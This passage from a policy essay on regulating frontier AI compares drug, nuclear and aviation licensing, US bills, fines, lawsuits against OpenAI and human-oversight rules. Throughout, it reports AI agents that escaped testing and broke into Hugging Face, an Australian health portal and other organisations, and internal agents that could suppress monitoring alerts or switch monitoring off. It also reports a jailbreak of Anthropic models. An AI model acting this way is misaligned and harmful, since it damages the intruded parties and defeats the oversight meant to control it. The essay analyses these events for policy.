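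Medicines offer a more controlled comparison. From 1957, companies sold thalidomide as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children. Thousands of them were born in West Germany, where the manufacturer didn't have to prove to a regulator that the drug was safe. In the United States, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the thalidomide application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until reports of harm arrived from Europe. The FDA counted 17 affected American children. Canada also reviewed new drugs before sale, but its reviewers didn't use their power to refuse thalidomide, and it harmed more than 100 children there.

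In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to show that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The FDA applied the new standard to older products and by 1984 had found 1,051 out of 3,443 ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, although other researchers attribute part of the fall to other causes.

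Before they let an owner build or run a reactor, nuclear regulators can demand an analysis of what it would do if its pipes broke or its power failed. Our World in Data, a research site, estimates that nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity worldwide, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal. Most of the difference comes from coal's air pollution, so we can learn little about licensing from the comparison. Strict licensing is one of several reasons nuclear plants are expensive. Two reactors in Georgia cost more than $30 billion and opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024.

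These industries show that harm can be very rare under prior approval, and the thalidomide case is good evidence that prior approval can prevent some harm. But their regulators learned much of what they know from disasters, so the record is stronger evidence that regulation can make harm rare and repairable than that it can prevent irreversible harm.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA had certified the design of the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving false readings.

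The FAA had long allowed manufacturers' employees to check compliance on its behalf. According to the US transport department's inspector general, the FAA eventually delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA staff didn't fully understand the change. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second MAX crashed about three months after the analysis.

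Delegation doesn't always end this way, since flying became much safer during decades when the FAA delegated a lot of work. But with the MAX, the FAA no longer knew enough to notice what Boeing had left out. An authority that licensed frontier models would start in that position, because nearly all the expertise is at the companies. It could hire outside assessors, but they would need to be independent of the developers that pay them.

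### How AI models differ

Nobody has a settled test of whether a frontier model is safe, whereas engineers know roughly how much load a wing should bear. Testing alone can't easily prove that a failure is very rare. As a rule of thumb, if a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing with that confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, all of which have to resemble real use.

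Developers also change models after release. They retrain them and connect them to new tools, so a model that could only write text last month may now be able to send emails. The FDA partly addresses such changes in medical devices that use AI by letting a manufacturer describe a range of future updates in advance and get approval for them together with the device. This works when the manufacturer can predict what an update will do, but developers of frontier models are often surprised by what their models can do.

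Another problem is that a regulator may be unable to recall an AI system it has approved. The FAA kept the 737 MAX out of American service for 20 months. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it just as completely, but once it has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the regulator can't undo a mistaken decision to permit publication.

A permit for release would not have applied to the July attack, because OpenAI was still testing its agents. But the rules for medicines and nuclear power also require steps at earlier stages. An American company must notify the FDA before it tests a new drug on people, and the FDA has 30 days to stop the trial. Reactor owners need permission to build as well as to operate. A legislature could require a permit for the most hazardous AI tests, with conditions on the sandbox and on how many agents may run at once. Developers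 run tests constantly, so the law would have to specify the few that could endanger outsiders.

### Licensing or resilience

Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly once available. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement powers that could include requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model and perhaps to develop one. They acknowledged that licensing could slow innovation and that developers might capture the regulator.

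Two McGill University professors make a more democratic version of the argument in an essay that Stuff, a South African technology site, republished. They want an independent regulator that can refuse to approve a model, as drug regulators can refuse a medicine, and they want ordinary people to set its standards. They accept that nobody can license AI in general, since the term covers everything from advertising to robots. But a regulator could decide whether a company may release a particular model or a police force may use it, and review those decisions continually. Their strongest point is that "How safe is safe enough?" is a moral question, so expertise alone can't answer it. It is less clear how citizens would turn their answer into a test that a model can pass or fail.

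Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose licensing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly and existing rules restrict risky uses in fields such as medicine. This would give societies time to adapt. They would rather build resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it, through better computer security, incident reporting and ordinary rules for each sector. They think licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies and would fail once cheaper computing let others build similar models without permission.

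They also argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. Someone asking for a persuasive email may be a salesman or a fraudster, so it makes more sense to improve email filters than to make the model refuse. This argument is convincing for fraud, where the harm depends on context, but less so for an agent that breaks into a company on its own initiative.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports both sides. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intruders and its staff repaired the damage, as advocates of resilience would hope, and the agents relied partly on credentials that users had carelessly left online. But the slow adoption of AI protected nobody, because the model that did most of the damage had no customers. Ordinary sector rules would not have helped much either, since no sector regulator was responsible for OpenAI's internal tests.

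A government can improve computer security and license a small number of models at the same time. The disagreement is about whether licensing is worth the concentration of power it may cause. If the worst plausible outcome is a series of costly break-ins, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that it isn't. Resilience helps much less against harm that nobody could recover from, but they consider such harm speculative.

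### Executive Order 14409 and the export controls of June 2026

The American government has so far chosen voluntary review. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs federal agencies to design a framework in which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models.

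BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials wanted 14. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it sets up a substantial process for reviewing models. A later Congress could make that process compulsory. But the framework's tests concern cyber capabilities, so it might not cover a model that poses a serious biological risk. The tests are also classified, so the public can't judge whether the threshold is sensible, which Fuller would have found troubling if the review became law.

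Within weeks, the administration showed that it could block a model without a licensing law. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned the treasury secretary about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Amodei refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, calling the jailbreak narrow. The administration then imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones in real time, so it removed public access everywhere.

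White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts thought might be impossible. The government let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak. It also persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations the White House had vetted.

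For part of June, two leading developers needed the government's consent in practice, but no statute set out what they had to prove or how long officials could take. Dean Ball, who wrote most of the administration's 2025 AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that its requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". He had an interest, but his complaint is a good argument for a licensing statute. If officials are going to block models, a law can at least require them to publish their criteria, meet deadlines and defend a refusal in court.

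### Bills for compulsory review

The bill that comes closest to requiring prior approval is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, possibly 60, to look for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help people build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

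If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could release the model. American drug law had a similar default before 1962, and it nearly let thalidomide onto the market. The default protects developers from officials who never decide, but an understaffed agency could approve models by accident. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, so the NSA would need enough staff of its own.

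Most other proposals would let developers release a model unless officials find a specific danger. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would license the organisations that assess developers instead of licensing models, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend development, deployment or internal use that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports. The secretary could use this power to stop a dangerous test inside a company, but only if he or she knew about it.

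CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal judge to halt a model, and other agencies could not suspend one. The risk would have to be imminent and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Requiring a judge's approval would protect against another improvised ban like the one in June, but the government would have to prove a danger that perhaps only the developer could see.

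The AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Yet it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so it probably wouldn't have covered the attack.

| Measure | When officials can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Before release, if the developer agrees | Test the model, but not refuse it |
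| American AI Security Act | Before first release, and before deployment of a substantially modified version | Make release depend on changes, if they meet the deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | When they find an imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend development, deployment or internal use |
| Anthropic's draft | When they find an imminent risk above the casualty or damage threshold | Ask a judge to halt the model |
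| AI Kill Switch Act | After a covered incident | Order a slowdown or shutdown |

Senators have also considered prior review. A bill in the 118th U.S. Congress, which ended in January 2025, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell proposed independent audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release covered models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled.

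Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If Trump vetoed a licensing bill and every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 senators from outside the party to override him.

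## Fines, lawsuits and court orders

Without a licensing law, American authorities mostly have to act after a developer has done something wrong. They can fine the company, sue it or ask a judge to order it to change. This threat may deter developers from breaking the rules, but only if doing so costs them more than it earns.

### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money obeys a rule when

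*g* < *p* × *F*

where *g* is what the company gains by breaking the rule, *p* is the probability that it has to pay a penalty and *F* is the size of that penalty. If a company can save $10 million by skipping a test and has a one in ten chance of paying, the penalty has to exceed $100 million.

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The AI Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

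| Law | Highest penalty | Expected cost at a 10% chance of paying | Expected cost at a 50% chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| AI Act, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $60 million | $300 million |

Suppose a safety test would delay a new model by a month, and skipping the test would bring the company an extra $150 million in profit. A single SB 53 penalty of $1 million, about 26 minutes of the company's sales, wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to pay. The maximum European fine would deter it if the chance of paying were above 25%.

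Turnover is easy to confuse with the run rate that AI companies like to announce, which is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. If a company's monthly sales rise steadily from $1 billion in January to $3 billion in December, its turnover for the year is $24 billion but its run rate in December is $36 billion. The European ceiling of 3% of turnover would be $720 million rather than $1.08 billion. Because the Act uses the previous year's turnover, the maximum fine for a fast-growing company is also less than 3% of its current sales.

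The table shows the regulators at their strongest because it assumes the highest possible penalty, while both laws tie the amount to how serious the violation was. On the other hand, real companies care about more than money. Their engineers may refuse to work on something reckless, and customers may leave after a scandal.

Small fines can weaken people's other motives for following a rule. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 on an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents had apparently come to see lateness as a service they could buy. A $1 million penalty could plausibly have the same effect on a software company's board, though a board may not reason as parents do.

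### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

The probability in Becker's formula also depends on whether the authority can collect the money. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. Data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the French authority added €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying. The Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total more than €95 million, and Clearview isn't publicly known to have paid any of them. It has no office in the EU and maintains that European data-protection law doesn't apply to it.

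Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because the company's customers were foreign police forces. A higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025 and sent the case back, so the fine was still in dispute three years after it was issued.

Frontier developers would find it harder than Clearview did to ignore a European fine, because they have European offices and paying customers, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale. Clearview was an unusually difficult target because it had little to lose in Europe. But its case shows that a developer can cause harm in a country where it has no business and have little reason to fear that country's fines.

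### The cost of being told to stop

Fines are only part of what a company risks. If *q* is the probability that an authority orders it to stop or withdraw a model, and *L* is what that order would cost, the condition becomes

*g* < *pF* + *qL*

If one model brings in half the sales of the company with a $20 billion turnover, an order keeping it off the market for three months would cost the company $2.5 billion in sales. At a 10% chance of such an order, the expected loss is $250 million, about four times the expected European fine at the same probability. The loss in profit would be smaller because the company would also save on computing, but it may lose customers to rivals for good.

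The AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. California's SB 53 provides only for penalties, so the state needs another law to stop a model's release or use.

A withdrawal order is a weaker threat when the model has no customers, as with the internal model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. An order to stop training or testing such a model does more harm to its developer, because it lets competitors catch up.

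### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The title page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. It doesn't cite SB 53, under which the state's emergency office had decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack.

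The unfair-competition claim partly concerns whether OpenAI was honest when it assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The California Attorney General alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and kept testing after it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents entered code repositories, websites and foreign government databases without permission. For the nuisance claim, California argues that the potential harm to businesses and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

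The complaint's figure of more than 80 losses of control counts cases that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK. Bonta blurred this distinction when he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", because some of the others may have been trivial. An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report, says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, according to the complaint. If so, the public had heard of about a third of the incidents OpenAI knew about, which suggests that incidents are unlikely to be detected when a company stays quiet.

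Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

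Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office had served the company with subpoenas (binding demands for evidence) in the autumn. It alleges OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta's staff told the Los Angeles Times that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", because the company hasn't answered their detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

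OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company had investigated openly, published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Anthropic's models did break into other organisations too, but that doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own tests. Pusateri's point is stronger as an objection to the remedy, since an order against one company would leave its rivals free to run the same tests.

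OpenAI may defeat some of the state's claims. The public nuisance claim is particularly uncertain. A nuisance usually continues until somebody removes it, like lead paint in old houses, but OpenAI can say that the attack is over and that it has fixed its test environment. California would have to persuade the judge that OpenAI's way of testing is itself the continuing danger.

### What a judge could order

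Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained through unfair competition and give up any resulting profits. The state may struggle to find such profits, because the test earned nothing and nobody bought the model that did most of the damage. It might have more success recovering money that OpenAI received from customers who relied on misleading safety promises.

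An order about testing would probably benefit the public more than the money. But a judge would have to decide what counts as a secure sandbox, and OpenAI's staff know much more about that than anyone in the courtroom. The judge could appoint an outside expert to inspect the company and report back, then hold OpenAI in contempt if it disobeyed the order.

Federal judges have supervised another powerful Californian company, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), with poor results. In 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded and killed eight people. A jury convicted the company of safety crimes in 2016, and a judge put it on probation for five years. Another judge, William Alsup, questioned its managers for much of that time about how they trimmed trees near power lines. PG&E's equipment still started fires that killed more than 100 people during the probation, and Alsup wrote when it ended that he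 had failed to rehabilitate the company. He couldn't shut it down, because millions of people needed its electricity. OpenAI isn't yet that hard to replace, though a court might hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals and government agencies use every day.

### Counting violations

California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The two named defendants are OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so each violation could cost them a combined $5,000. The total could be trivial or enormous, depending on what the court counts as one violation.

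| What counts as one violation | Number | Highest penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | about 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action in Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack | about 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each user who saw a misleading promise about safety (assuming one million users) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

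The penalties in the table range from less than the maximum fine for a single SB 53 violation to more than eight times the European ceiling for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. To deter a company that gains $150 million and has a 50% chance of having to pay, California would need to prove 60,000 violations.

Californian courts have accepted large counts of violations in cases about misleading statements. The state sued Johnson & Johnson for hiding the risks of pelvic mesh implants from doctors and patients. A trial judge counted about 275,000 misleading communications and fined the company $1,250 for each, about $344 million in total. In 2022 an appeals court removed some of the violations and reduced the penalty to $302 million. Bonta's office would therefore gain most by persuading the court to count OpenAI's statements to the public as violations, although each would have to be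 likely to mislead someone.

The law also limits the fines judges can impose. The statute requires them to consider how serious the misconduct was and how much the defendant is worth, and the constitution forbids excessive fines. A $5 billion penalty for one company's assurances about testing would almost certainly lead to years of appeals.

### Lawsuits to halt development

Other plaintiffs want more than safer testing. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children who used ChatGPT. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the state asked the judge for a temporary order to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails. The request was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Pusateri said OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable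 models until it had more safeguards. That may make a temporary order seem less necessary, but the pause is voluntary and OpenAI can end it at any time.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and a court order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Nobody knows how to prove that a model shares human values, so the exception might never apply.

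On 12 November, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked the San Francisco court to stop all five from developing or deploying anything more capable than their current best models. Like Bonta, the groups rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but as private plaintiffs they must show that they lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the groups may meet this first requirement.

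The nonprofits' case treats all five companies alike, which answers OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. But the nonprofits are asking one judge to order a freeze that Congress and the California Legislature have declined to impose. Under Nemitz's essentiality principle, that decision belongs to the legislature. The plaintiffs could reply that they only want the court to apply a statute already in force, and that courts exist partly to act in emergencies, before legislators can pass a new law. Even so, an appeals court could easily overturn a broad ban based on a law about business practices.

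### The European Commission and the FTC

The European Commission received OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to its information requests on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). The Commission wants to know how many incidents occurred, which affected European companies and how the developers have changed their risk assessments. Anthropic's case involves three organisations that Claude broke into after a testing partner, Irregular, accidentally gave it real internet access. The model used simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

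Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the answers. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Whether the AI Act covers testing is disputed, but this theory might help the Commission because developers of the riskiest models already have a duty to assess risks.

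Opening proceedings wouldn't establish that either company broke the law. The Commission would have to gather evidence, tell the companies its preliminary findings and hear their defence before it could fine them. The companies could then challenge any fine in court. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. At that speed, any fine over the events of summer 2026 would come around the end of 2028, after developers had replaced their models several times.

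The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* describes demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an Axios source who said the agency also plans to question senior executives under oath.

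The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Its stronger tool is an order, which usually lasts 20 years and carries penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC order on privacy. Its share price rose when the press reported the deal, and investors seem to have feared something worse. The agency can also impose more unusual remedies, and in 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition models built with users' pictures. Deleting a frontier model would cost a company far more than most fines, so the possibility might get a board's attention. But the FTC would need to link the violation to the model, and that link is less obvious for a dangerous test than for training on photographs without permission.

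### Australia's response

The Australian government was itself a victim of OpenAI's agents. In June 2026, one of them broke into a web portal linked to the country's healthcare system, and the public didn't hear about it until September. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an article compiled partly by AI from other news reports, says OpenAI noticed the breach in August and then wrote to a low-level public inbox. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries within the government too. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent obtained no personal information.

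A parliamentary committee with members from both main parties was already examining AI. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) says the committee's remit ranges from productivity to national security and its report is due on 30 November. The committee sent Albanese early advice in October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wants the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wants companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies see the models early. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee and said the company would support compulsory incident reporting.

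The Australian government announced on 10 November that it would create an AI safety regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). Albanese's Labor Party plans "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). According to Head Topics, companies that report incidents on time would get some protection from penalties, much as American pilots do. This makes sense under Becker's formula, because companies would expect to lose less by reporting an incident than by hiding it.

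The government is also considering a crime of failing to prevent an AI model from breaking the law. Criminal law usually requires intent, and neither OpenAI nor its employees intended to attack an Australian portal. Australia has had a similar crime for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if its employee or agent bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A version for AI would make the developer show that its sandbox and monitoring were adequate, which is fair because the developer has most of the evidence.

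Australia responded quickly by the standards of legislation, but none of this is likely to apply to OpenAI's past conduct. Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the company may face no Australian penalty for the breach that prompted the response.

### Harm that no company could pay for

Victims can also sue for compensation, whereas a regulator's fine goes to the state. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that developers should be liable for damage when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. A California law cited by nonprofits already prevents developers from defending themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Athrappully (2026) explains in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

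In principle, liability gives a company a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond that amount, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a developer worth $200 billion could spend $5 billion to reduce the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $10 billion to the public, so the developer ought to take it. But the developer can lose only its $200 billion, so the precaution is worth just $2 billion to its shareholders, and they save money by skipping it. Higher fines don't help, because the developer can't pay more than it is worth, and if the catastrophe killed everyone, no court would be left to award damages.

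A company can be liable for more than it can pay, as happened in Japan's nuclear industry. Japanese law made the Tokyo Electric Power Company liable without limit for the 2011 accident at its Fukushima plant. Officials estimate that the cleanup and compensation will cost more than 20 trillion yen, which the company couldn't have paid alone. The government took control of it in 2012 and has kept it going with public money. Clearview had the same problem on a much smaller scale. When Americans sued it over their photographs, it couldn't afford a suitable settlement, so they accepted a 23% stake in the company instead.

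One remedy is compulsory insurance. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more if its testing is careless. Each American nuclear plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the plant owners share the bill up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool would give AI developers a financial interest in one another's safety.

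But $16 billion is far below the cost of Fukushima, and insurers struggle to price the risk of an event that has never happened. Athrappully reports that, according to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic itself warned in a filing to the American securities regulator that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance could still improve safety against ordinary break-ins, and some of the same precautions would presumably make worse incidents less likely.

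Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court should add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. Suppose one in every thousand escapes like the one in July would cause $1 trillion of damage. The court would add a thousandth of that, $1 billion, to the damages for each escape. Developers would then pay for disasters in advance, which would give them a reason to prevent even those they could not pay for afterward.

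Weil's method is weak because it depends on the number of escapes per disaster. If there is one disaster per million escapes rather than one per thousand, the extra damages fall from $1 billion to $1 million, and nobody has data that could settle which ratio is closer. The method also relies on earlier accidents as warnings, so it has no effect on a developer whose first serious accident is the catastrophe.

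American courts would resist such awards as well. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. If cleaning up after an escape cost the victim $2 million, that rule of thumb would keep punitive damages below $20 million. Weil hopes that judges will count harm that could have happened, as the Court has sometimes allowed, but he also wants legislators to change the law. California, for example, permits punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, which would be hard to prove against a developer that was merely careless.

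Damages of $1 billion per escape would also give a company that had lost control of its agents 80 times a strong incentive to hide the escapes. Legislators could reduce the damages for incidents that a developer reports promptly, as Australia plans to do with its penalties, and keep full damages for incidents it hides.

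## Requiring people to oversee AI systems

Fines and damages give a company reasons to be careful, but it still needs people who can tell when an AI system is going wrong and stop it. A legal duty of human oversight requires the company to have such people in place. Legislators like this form of operational control because it seems to combine a machine's speed with a person's judgement.

### What Article 14 requires

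Under Article 14 of the AI Act, developers of high-risk systems will have to enable overseers to understand, override and stop the systems, and to stay alert to automation bias. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must also be able to watch for faults and interpret the output correctly, and the stop button must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". The safe state matters because stopping can be dangerous. For example, a self-driving car that simply switched off on a motorway when its driver told it to stop might kill the driver.

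Developers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

The article doesn't require overseers to catch a given share of the system's errors, so a developer might try to comply by providing a manual, a warning and a stop button. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* also describes responsibility for automation bias as unevenly divided between developers and deployers. The developer has to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases an employee must get through in an hour, which probably matters more than any warning.

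### Approving, watching and setting limits

People can oversee a system by approving each decision, by watching it and intervening, or by setting limits before it starts.

| Form of oversight | In a benefits office | With an AI agent that writes software | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | A caseworker signs off every refusal | A programmer confirms every command | It is slow, and people start to approve without looking |
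| Watching and intervening | A supervisor follows the refusals and halts the system if they surge | A programmer reads the agent's log and interrupts it | The harm may happen before anyone reacts |
| Setting limits in advance | The system may grant claims but never refuse them | The agent has no access to the internet | Someone has to foresee the danger, and the limits have to hold |

Apart from the double check on biometric matches, Article 14 doesn't say which form of human oversight a company should use. Scholars of autonomous weapons have argued about this for years. Some think a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure and use the weapon only where it will behave as they intend.

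In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) agreed with the second group that a person can control a machine from far away or long beforehand, but doubted that existing military procedures would be enough for future weapons. They also argued that including a person in the process doesn't guarantee control, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little.

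### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two conditions a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. They adapted both from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change to match.
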